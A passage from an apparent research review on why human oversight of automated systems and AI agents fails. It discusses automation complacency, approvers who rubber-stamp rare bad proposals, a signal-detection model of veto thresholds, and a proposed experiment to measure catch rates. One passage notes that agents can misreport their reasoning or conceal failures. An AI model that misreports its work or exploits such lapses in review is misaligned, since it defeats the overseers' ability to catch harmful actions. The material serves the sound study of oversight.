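Little else that Uber knew about the operator would have revealed this. The operator had completed a three-week training programme, had since driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had no disciplinary record and had received an award for performance in the last quarter of 2017. The operator's own account would not have helped either. In an interview after the crash, the operator said the phone had been in a purse and that they had been using the vehicle's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. This is an extreme example of the weakness of self-report, because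 a person in that position has strong reasons to misremember or mislead.

The recordings would have shown the problem, but supervisors rarely watched them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Staff usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, so the number does not show how common the behaviour was. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each vehicle from two operators to one. It later went back to two and installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

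Such a camera would probably have caught the operator in Tempe, but it would have missed the drivers on the Swedish test track because they were looking straight at the obstacle.

The NTSB calls the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The label fits, because the system was still in development and Uber had good reason to expect it to fail. But this is one case, and the operator chose to watch television, in addition to any drift in attention that reliable automation may have caused. The board had already named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of level 2 cars on public roads, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Crash investigations can show that this kind of inattention happens outside laboratories, but they can't measure how often, because they only examine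 drives that ended in a crash.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, extended the question to AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One described long exchanges made up mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. Some knew at the time that they weren't checking and had decided that the task did not deserve it. Others realised only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

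The main experiment had 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the work over, they had to run hidden checks on the code and get a pass. The researchers had told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

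The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants did three tasks, one of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figures depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The improvement between rounds remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. Success also rose with programming skill, from 17% of silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

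Participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had failed to resolve the defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved it and 4.12 when they hadn't. Confidence hardly fell in the second round, even though participants had seen their earlier results by then.

Dissanayake and colleagues make sense of this by separating three things that people call oversight:

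- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, measured by ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading code, going back to the requirements or running extra tests.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Trust ratings are closest to measuring perceived oversight, and the catch rate is closest to measuring effective oversight. The researchers coded participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each attempt at oversight got. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, so most misses happened when people had checked the work but still did not catch the defect.

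| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero and the code would return 50. Rerunning the supplied example, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, might miss it. To think of the refund test, a programmer had to ask how this particular code might go wrong, much as the developer with the 200-gigabyte folder has to ask who might need files that nobody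 has opened for ninety days.

The 28 successes exclude four cases in which people recognised the defect but couldn't repair it. An approver only has to reject defective work, so counting these cases gives a better figure to compare with a catch rate: 32 of 71, or 45%. This figure still doesn't measure how often people rejected or needlessly changed correct code.

Some of the conditions also favored careful checking. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, participants had no short deadline, and some suspected a trap after the first round. But a few said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if it mattered. The programmers also reviewed changes the agent had already made, whereas an approval request comes before the action.

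### Why gaze and activity were weak markers

The researchers tracked participants' eyes with glasses, measured their heart rate and breathing with a watch, and logged every keystroke and cursor movement. If any of these measurements had reliably distinguished the people who found defects from those who missed them, a company could monitor its approvers without planting errors.

The relationship between gaze and resolving silent defects reversed when the researchers compared participants with themselves. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when they resolved the defect, 147 a minute compared with 167. But these pooled figures mixed the effect of careful checking with differences in how people move their eyes. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about 7 more fixations a minute in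 the task they got right, so an alarm set to the pooled pattern would have gone off at the wrong moments.

Eye tracking also has a more basic limit. It can show that someone looked at a line of code, but the refund defect was an omission, so the screen showed only code that seemed reasonable.

The amount of activity was no better at showing whether someone was watching. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not differ between defects that people resolved and those they missed. A programmer can ask the agent to "check the code" five times without looking for anything in particular. Participants spent a larger share of their time not typing in the tasks where they succeeded, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, but the log would look the same if they were distracted. Nothing in the watch data distinguished successes from failures.

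Time on the task did differ, averaging 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones. Part of that gap is probably repair time, since anyone who found a defect then had to fix it. An approver who vetoes a request has nothing to repair, so time may be a weaker marker in approval than it was here.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions did carry some information. These ratings averaged 4.14 when participants had resolved the silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, in the task they got right. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally gave high ratings did not generally check more than people who gave low ones. Some questionnaires can therefore be informative,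 but a thoroughness score collected after the work is finished comes too late to stop a bad action, and people would soon learn what to answer if their employer used it to judge them.

A visible failure may briefly sharpen attention. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result holds, vigilance can change within minutes, which is another reason a single questionnaire at the end of a session may miss it.

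### An experiment that would measure the catch rate

Only two of these measures bear directly on whether an approver would stop a bad proposal. One is whether they veto a proposal the experimenters know is bad, and the other is whether they open the evidence that would expose it. A better version of Du and colleagues' simulator experiment could still compare advance explanations with requests for permission, and add these two measures.

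It would vary two things independently, whether the system gives a reason and whether it asks for permission. That makes four groups. The messages might look like this:

| | Permission asked | Permission not asked |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | "Delete export-old?" | "Deleting export-old in 30 seconds." |
| **Reason** | "No program has opened export-old for 90 days. Delete it?" | "No program has opened export-old for 90 days. Deleting it in 30 seconds." |

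Every message names the action and gives the same 30 seconds of warning, so the top and bottom rows differ only in the reason. Du and colleagues did not test the reason separately from the warning. In the right-hand column the person can still stop the action, as under management by exception, so vetoes can be counted in all four groups.

If the system asks permission and nobody answers, the folder remains intact, and an analyst might mistakenly credit the person with a catch. The researchers should count only active refusals as catches and report unanswered requests separately.

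Each person would handle, say, 50 proposals, of which 49 are good and one is bad. The bad one would arrive at an unpredictable point after the thirtieth, when the system has built up a record of success. Its rationale would be true but insufficient, like the fact that the folder had gone unused for ninety days. One click would open a log showing that the finance department uses the folder every year. Every good proposal would have the same kind of log, so having one would not reveal which proposal was bad.

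The researchers would then record the catch rate, the false-veto rate on the 49 good proposals, and how often people opened the log before deciding. They would need the false-veto rate because a rationale might make people refuse both good and bad proposals less often, and the catch rate alone cannot separate that change in veto threshold from a change in sensitivity. The record of opened logs would help explain a miss. A person who never opened the log could not have found out about the auditors, while one who opened it and still approved is closer to the five cases in which programmers produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise it.

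A trust questionnaire would still be worth including, but midway through a routine stretch, perhaps after the twentieth proposal. The researchers could then test whether trust predicts catches without repeating the problem in the Swedish study, where drivers rated their trust after they knew how the event ended.

The drawback of rare errors is that they need a lot of people. With one bad proposal each, every participant contributes a single yes or no to the catch rate. Suppose that 28% of people catch the bad proposal without a reason, about the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects in their first round, and that a reason cuts this to 14%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

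*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ (0.28 − 0.14)² ≈ 129.

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle term measures how much individual yes-or-no results vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to detect. With 129 people in each group, the researchers would expect about 36 catches in one group and 18 in the other. An exact test, which is more conservative, would need about 146 people per group.

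Comparing any two of the four groups in this way takes 129 people in each, or 516 altogether. Testing whether a reason has a different effect when the system also asks permission takes many more. If a reason halved the catch rate when the system asked permission and made no difference otherwise, the researchers would need about 290 people per group, or nearly 1,200 in all. Du and colleagues' whole experiment had 32 people. Even with 32 in each of two groups, a study would detect a drop in the catch rate from 28% to 14% less than three times in ten.

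The first bad proposal a participant sees best resembles ordinary work, where the approver has no particular reason to expect one. The programmers nearly doubled their success after seeing the results of their first three tasks, and a participant who has just caught a bad deletion will probably read the next request differently. Giving each person ten bad proposals would save money, but the later ones would be less like ordinary work.

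## How reliable systems draw attention away from checking

Suppose that the first time the coding agent asks to delete a folder, the developer opens it and finds that the agent was right. The same happens with the next dozen requests. Each check takes a few minutes and turns up nothing while other work piles up, so the developer starts checking only the large folders, and later hardly any. Eventually a bad deletion goes through. If nobody needs the files for months, the developer doesn't learn of the mistake and gives the next request even less attention.

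Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on people who work with automated systems, explains this kind of decline with a model based on attention. A person's tendency to become complacent depends partly on their disposition and partly on the system's record. This tendency matters most when several tasks compete for attention, because the person can then neglect the automated one. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit, though noticing a failure weakens it.

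Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, because the same shift of attention can produce both. Researchers had mostly treated them as separate problems. An operator who has stopped reading a gauge will miss a fault that the automation fails to report. If the automation reports the wrong fault, the operator may accept its diagnosis because they still haven't read the gauge. The model also covers an operator who reads the gauge but doesn't understand what it means, or gives it too little weight.

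Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower form of the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the system fails. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline as the system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. A developer who hasn't cleared a server by hand for a year may have forgotten that the finance department keeps its accounts in an odd place. Most of the experiments on complacency lasted a few hours, so they show how attention changes but provide little evidence about the loss of skill.

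### Missed failures in the flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

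After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. This drop in detection occurred only when people had competing tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation, since the people with nothing else to do had the most reason to be bored.

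This may also explain why an earlier experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, did not find complacency when people monitored air traffic with a computer's help. Monitoring was their main job, and they had little else to attend to.

In the 1993 experiment, even the automation with constant reliability failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the task more like ordinary work by having the automation fail only once in a session. People who also had other tasks were less likely to catch the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. An approver who has spent an afternoon accepting sound proposals is in a similar position, except that each proposal comes with a request for approval.

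### Omission and commission errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't report it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, and wrongly approving an AI's action is an error of this kind.

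Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Participants used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and it gave six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told everyone that these instruments were always accurate, and had warned the group with the aid that it could fail in both ways.

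The group with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, in the group without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This commission rate has no comparison group because the other group had no aid to follow.

On average, these participants underestimated the aid's reliability. It reported 94% of events, but their mean estimate afterwards was 81%. They also thought that about 18% of its recommendations were wrong, when only 6% were. On a trust questionnaire, they would have appeared more suspicious than necessary, yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong recommendations.

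Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said in a later questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An approver who sincerely reports having checked the evidence may be wrong in the same way.

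People might follow a bad recommendation because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look and believe the computer anyway. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations by giving a total of 200 students three written scenarios. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about a damaged aircraft, an overheating car or a nuclear reactor. The scenarios also stated how reliable each source was. Overall, the students did not prefer the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they generally chose whichever source was more reliable.

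Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, since students gave the gauges fair weight when both sources were described in writing. This is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The students answering hypothetical questions didn't have to manage a joystick, and reading that a gauge is 90% reliable is easier than working out what it means during a flight.

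### The checks that operators skipped

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, of the Berlin Institute of Technology, measured checking directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that sounded an alarm when it detected a fault, displayed a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but these were hidden until clicked and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the simulator's log recorded exactly which evidence each student had opened.

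For each fault, the researchers identified the readings an operator needed to verify the diagnosis, then calculated the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering a repair. This share averaged 0.60 over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly.

The aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Of the 23 participants in the analysis, 74% ordered the wrong repair. Those who avoided this error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who made it had opened 49%. The log recorded this behaviour before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, so hindsight couldn't have affected it, though it could have affected the trust ratings in the Swedish test-track study.

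Among those who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 80% had checked it incompletely. The other 20% had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong and accepted it anyway. The group is small, so the split could easily differ elsewhere, but it supports both parts of Parasuraman and Manzey's model, since most people had missed some of the evidence and the rest had it in front of them.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran a companion experiment in 2008 in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that only 21% of participants in that experiment accepted the later wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. The gap between 21% and 74% in such similar tasks suggests that neither is a general rate for commission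 errors.

### Training, experience and a second person

Bahner and colleagues compared operators whose aid had missed two of ten faults in training with operators who had only heard that it could fail. When no alarm was sounding, the first group checked the system more often, at 19.1 clicks a minute versus 14.4. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group failed to notice, versus 80% of the second.

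But both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally little and accepted the wrong one at about the same rate. Operators seem to have learned that the alarm was unreliable without becoming more suspicious of the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, operators who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the system more often when the aid was silent. A developer who catches an agent running the wrong test may likewise become more careful about tests but not about deletions.

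Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in crews of two. The table shows their results beside those of the Berlin experiment.

| Change | Omission errors | Commission errors | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that people must verify every recommendation | No significant effect | No significant effect | Skitka |
| The word "Verify" beside every recommendation | No significant effect | No significant effect | Skitka |
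| A second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect | Skitka |
| Training about both errors and how to avoid them | No significant effect | 2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training | Skitka |
| Missed alarms during training | 18% at the first missed alarm, compared with 80% | No difference between groups | Bahner and colleagues |

Training about the errors helped, but participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. The instruction to verify and the on-screen reminder had no detectable effect, though they are the remedies a software company could add most cheaply.

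The result for crews is not very surprising, because people often put less effort into a shared task and the second person also had other work. That person shared responsibility for monitoring but had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Two reviewers with no other work might do better, but the experiment did not test such pairs.

Making people accountable also had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots answerable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had more success by temporarily handing the automated task back to the person, who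 then monitored better when the automation resumed.

### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this research in 2000. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them at once, and should look less often at one that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency unless researchers show the person checked less than the best strategy would require.

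A simple version of that strategy compares the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is bad, *d* the probability that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from approving it and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the developer needs five minutes to ask about a folder and would always get the right answer, and that rebuilding the accounts lost in a bad deletion would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than one deletion in 480 is bad. If one in 100 is bad, skipping the check loses an average of 24 minutes per request. If one in 1,000 is bad, skipping it loses an average of 2.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the developer does better not to ask.

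Bahner and colleagues addressed the objection by comparing what operators checked with a standard, which most earlier studies had not done. But their standard lists the readings needed to verify a diagnosis and doesn't establish that verifying it was worth the effort. By the fourteenth fault, the aid had given 11 correct diagnoses in the session and no wrong ones. Participants received €40 for completing the study, so it isn't clear what they stood to lose from a wrong repair. Their checking was incomplete, with a score of 0.60, but it may still have been rational.

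The 1999 flight-simulator experiment is a better test because the gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid's messages, so checking took little more than a glance. Participants also estimated that about 18% of the aid's recommendations were wrong. If they believed anything close to that during the flight, skipping such a quick check is hard to defend, although they were students working for course credit and may not have cared much about the result.

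The group with the aid did not seem to gain anything elsewhere either. Their joystick control did not differ significantly from that of the group without the aid, although it should have improved if they had moved attention from the gauges to something more useful. This result also fits poorly with the attentional model, in which attention goes to competing tasks. There may have been too little extra attention to improve a difficult task, or some of it may not have gone to anything useful.

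Evidence also supports the rational account. Participants with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, so relying on it helped overall. In the Berlin experiment, the operators who had never seen a missed alarm learned quickly from the first one and checked more afterwards, as a sensible sampler would. Their omission rate fell from 80% at the tenth fault to 22% at the thirteenth.

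The rational account is weakest where people have to learn *p* from their own checks. Suppose one deletion in 100 is bad and the developer checks one request in ten. Over 1,000 requests, the developer will check 100 and can expect to find one of the ten bad deletions, so the correct estimate of *p* is one in 100. But a developer who counts every unchecked approval as a success will estimate one in 1,000, which is ten times too low. Because that estimate is below the threshold of one in 480, the developer will stop checking, which would be the right decision if the estimate were correct.

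The objection therefore doesn't fully explain the results. People skipped easy checks that their own estimates would justify, and the feedback loop Parasuraman and Manzey describe could make those estimates too favourable over time. A system that rarely fails may also affect how much evidence people need before they refuse, separately from how often they check.

### What a request changes

Someone monitoring an automated system has to notice without help that something needs attention. An approver gets a request that interrupts other work, and under management by consent, the agent doesn't act until the approver answers. This should prevent most omission errors for the actions the agent asks about, but it may not prevent commission errors, because the approver can answer without looking for evidence outside the request.

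The Berlin experiment supports this prediction. The wrong diagnosis came with an alarm, and operators had to click to acknowledge the fault. They knew they had a decision to make, and most still accepted the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues tested a setup even closer to an approval request. They gave three groups of engineering students different aids in the same life-support simulation, while a fourth group had none. The first aid gave only a diagnosis. The second added a list of actions for the operator to carry out by hand. The third showed a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out the whole repair if the operator confirmed it. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control, but complacency and automation bias appeared with each of them, whether operators carried out the repair themselves or only confirmed it.

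In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), by contrast, operators whose aid would act unless they vetoed it (management by exception) spent more time checking its diagnoses than operators whose aid only recommended actions. The comparison doesn't settle which arrangement keeps people more alert because, as Manzey and colleagues point out, the veto had a fixed time limit that the other condition lacked, and practice had strong effects.

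Even an approver who opens the right evidence can miss the problem. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggested that people follow wrong advice because they check only part of the evidence, discount contrary evidence, or look at it without taking it in. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page on the flight computer failed to see the error there. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson also notes that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the indications they expect to change. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the approach when pilots choose a different runway, and pilots often miss this because they don't expect it.

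Recent studies of AI systems show the same weakness in verification. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the programmers' misses came after they had checked the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 review describes experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. All of these people look at something, but not at independent evidence that the work is right.

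That independence is harder to get with an AI agent than it was in the simulators. Skitka's participants had gauges that were always accurate, and the Berlin operators could open readings that did not come from the aid. An approver who wants to check an agent's proposal often has only the agent's report of what it found, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can misreport their reasoning or conceal failures. If the developer asks the agent whether a second copy of the accounts exists, the answer may repeat the proposal's mistake.

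Omission errors can still occur when an agent acts without asking for approval. If the agent classes the deletion as routine cleaning and goes ahead, the developer gets no prompt to check it, just as the students got no alert from their aid when a gauge moved into the red.

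## Rare bad proposals and repeated requests

An approver who reads every request still has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. The developer might notice something slightly odd about one deletion in five, and refusing all of those would make the agent nearly useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates this threshold from the ability to recognise a problem. It also gives a formula for the best threshold, which can mean approving almost all bad proposals when they are rare.

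### Sensitivity and the veto threshold

Suppose the developer's impression of how suspicious each proposal looks can be expressed as a score. Good proposals score 0 on average, but their scores vary because some look odd for innocent reasons. These scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for bad proposals follow a curve of the same shape with a higher average. The developer's sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The developer vetoes every proposal that scores above the veto threshold, written *k*.

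If *d′* is 0, bad proposals look exactly like good ones, and the developer can only guess. If *d′* is 1.5, the average bad proposal looks more suspicious than 93% of good ones. The curves still overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. If the developer lowers the threshold, they catch more bad proposals but also veto more good ones. To catch more without adding false vetoes, they need a higher *d′*, which usually means better evidence.

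Researchers can't see anyone's suspicion scores, but they can work out *d′* from the catch rate *C* and the false-veto rate *F*. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

*d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 7% becomes about −1.5. An approver who catches half of the bad proposals and vetoes 7% of the good ones has a *d′* of about 1.5, and so does one who catches 22% and vetoes 1.1%. The difference between the catch rate and the veto rate is 43 percentage points for the first approver and 21 for the second, although they are equally good at telling bad proposals from good ones.

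### The threshold that minimises cost

The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and how much each error costs. A veto is the cheaper choice when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both. More exactly, the approver should veto when the observed score is more than *β* times as likely to come from a bad proposal as from a good one, where

*β* = (P(good) ÷ P(bad)) × (cost of a false veto ÷ cost of a wrongful approval).

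For two normal curves of equal width, a score of *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from a bad proposal. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

*k* = *d′*/2 + ln *β* ÷ *d′*.

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the same result when both errors are equally bad. Its formula has no *d′*/2 term because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves.

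Suppose that the developer has a *d′* of 1.5, that 1% of proposals are bad, and that both errors do equal harm. There are 99 good proposals for every bad one, so *β* is 99. Its natural logarithm is about 4.60, so the threshold is 0.75 + 4.60 ÷ 1.5, or 3.81. The average bad proposal scores 1.5, and only about 1% of bad proposals score above 3.81. The best policy therefore approves the other 99% of bad proposals. The table shows how the results change for the same developer when a wrongful approval does more harm than a wrongful rejection.

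| Cost of a wrongful approval, relative to a false veto | *β* | Threshold *k* | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99 | 3.81 | 1.0% | 0.007% | 99.98% |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 2.28 | 22% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| 99 times | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |

In the first row, the developer is almost a rubber stamp. They can recognise many bad proposals as suspicious, but almost none are suspicious enough to be worth refusing.

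In that case, reading the requests would hardly be worth any effort. Over 10,000 requests, a developer who approved everything would make 100 wrongful approvals. The best policy would produce about 99 wrongful approvals and, on average, 0.7 false vetoes, which reduces the total by only about a third of one error.

Near-automatic approval can be the best policy for the approver and still be unsafe for everyone else, because the approver may bear only a small share of the harm from a bad action. Suppose that vetoing a good deletion takes 24 minutes of the developer's time, because the agent has to look for space elsewhere. Rebuilding the accounts lost to a bad deletion would take 40 hours, which is 100 times as long. But if the finance department does 36 of those hours, the developer's own share is only 10 times as long as the delay from a false veto. To minimize their own lost time, the developer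 should catch about 22% of bad deletions, while the company would want them to catch about 77% and accept many more interruptions.

Better evidence would reduce this conflict. If the request made bad deletions easier to recognise, doubling *d′* to 3, a developer in the second row of the table would catch 77% of bad proposals instead of 22% and wrongly veto only 1.2% of good ones.

Many approval requests give the approver little evidence about what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could be made to do so. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without its effects (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request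 to run a project's setup script looks the same whether the script is harmless or destroys files. If the approver has only the command to go on, *d′* is close to 0, so even with more care or a lower threshold, a useful catch rate comes with an almost equal false-veto rate. These reports show ways that review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Rare targets in visual search

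The formula describes what an approver should do to minimise losses, and people might behave differently. Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity most thoroughly in visual search, where people look for an object in a cluttered picture. The rarer the object, the more often people miss it when it is there, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

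Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 people, who each searched 1,400 pictures for a tool such as a hammer or a saw among toys, clothes, fruit and birds. They warned participants that tools would generally be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. The table gives the results for the ten participants who could not change their answers. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the group's average rates, using the formulas above.

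| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Participants missed three times as many tools when tools were rare, but they were just as good at telling pictures with tools from pictures without them. They missed more because they needed more evidence before answering "present". Between the first row and the last, this threshold rose by about 0.8 standard deviations. By the formula, it should rise by about 1.0, however serious each of the two errors is, so participants adjusted in the right direction and by nearly enough.

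Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because effects tended to be larger in smaller studies and more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

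Checking IDs is more like approving actions than searching for hammers is, because the checker has to accept or reject each case. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, the share of documents that didn't match their holders affected how readily people rejected an ID, but had no detectable effect on how well they told matches from mismatches.

An approver's task may also be harder than an overall rate of 1% suggests. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. An agent's bad proposals also come in many kinds, including deleting the wrong folder, sending a password to an outside service and overwriting a colleague's work.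 Even if one proposal in a hundred is bad, the developer may see a particular kind only once in several thousand requests.

Higher stakes seem to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. This fits the cost term in the formula, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. So an approver who knows that a bad deletion would be serious may still be influenced more by how rarely one occurs.

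### Quick answers, feedback and wandering minds

A higher threshold does not explain every miss. The other ten participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of pictures contained a tool, they missed 27% of the tools at first, but only 10% after corrections. They had seen many of the tools they initially missed but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Someone who approves a deletion may likewise realise the mistake half a second later, but that helps only if they can still stop or undo it.

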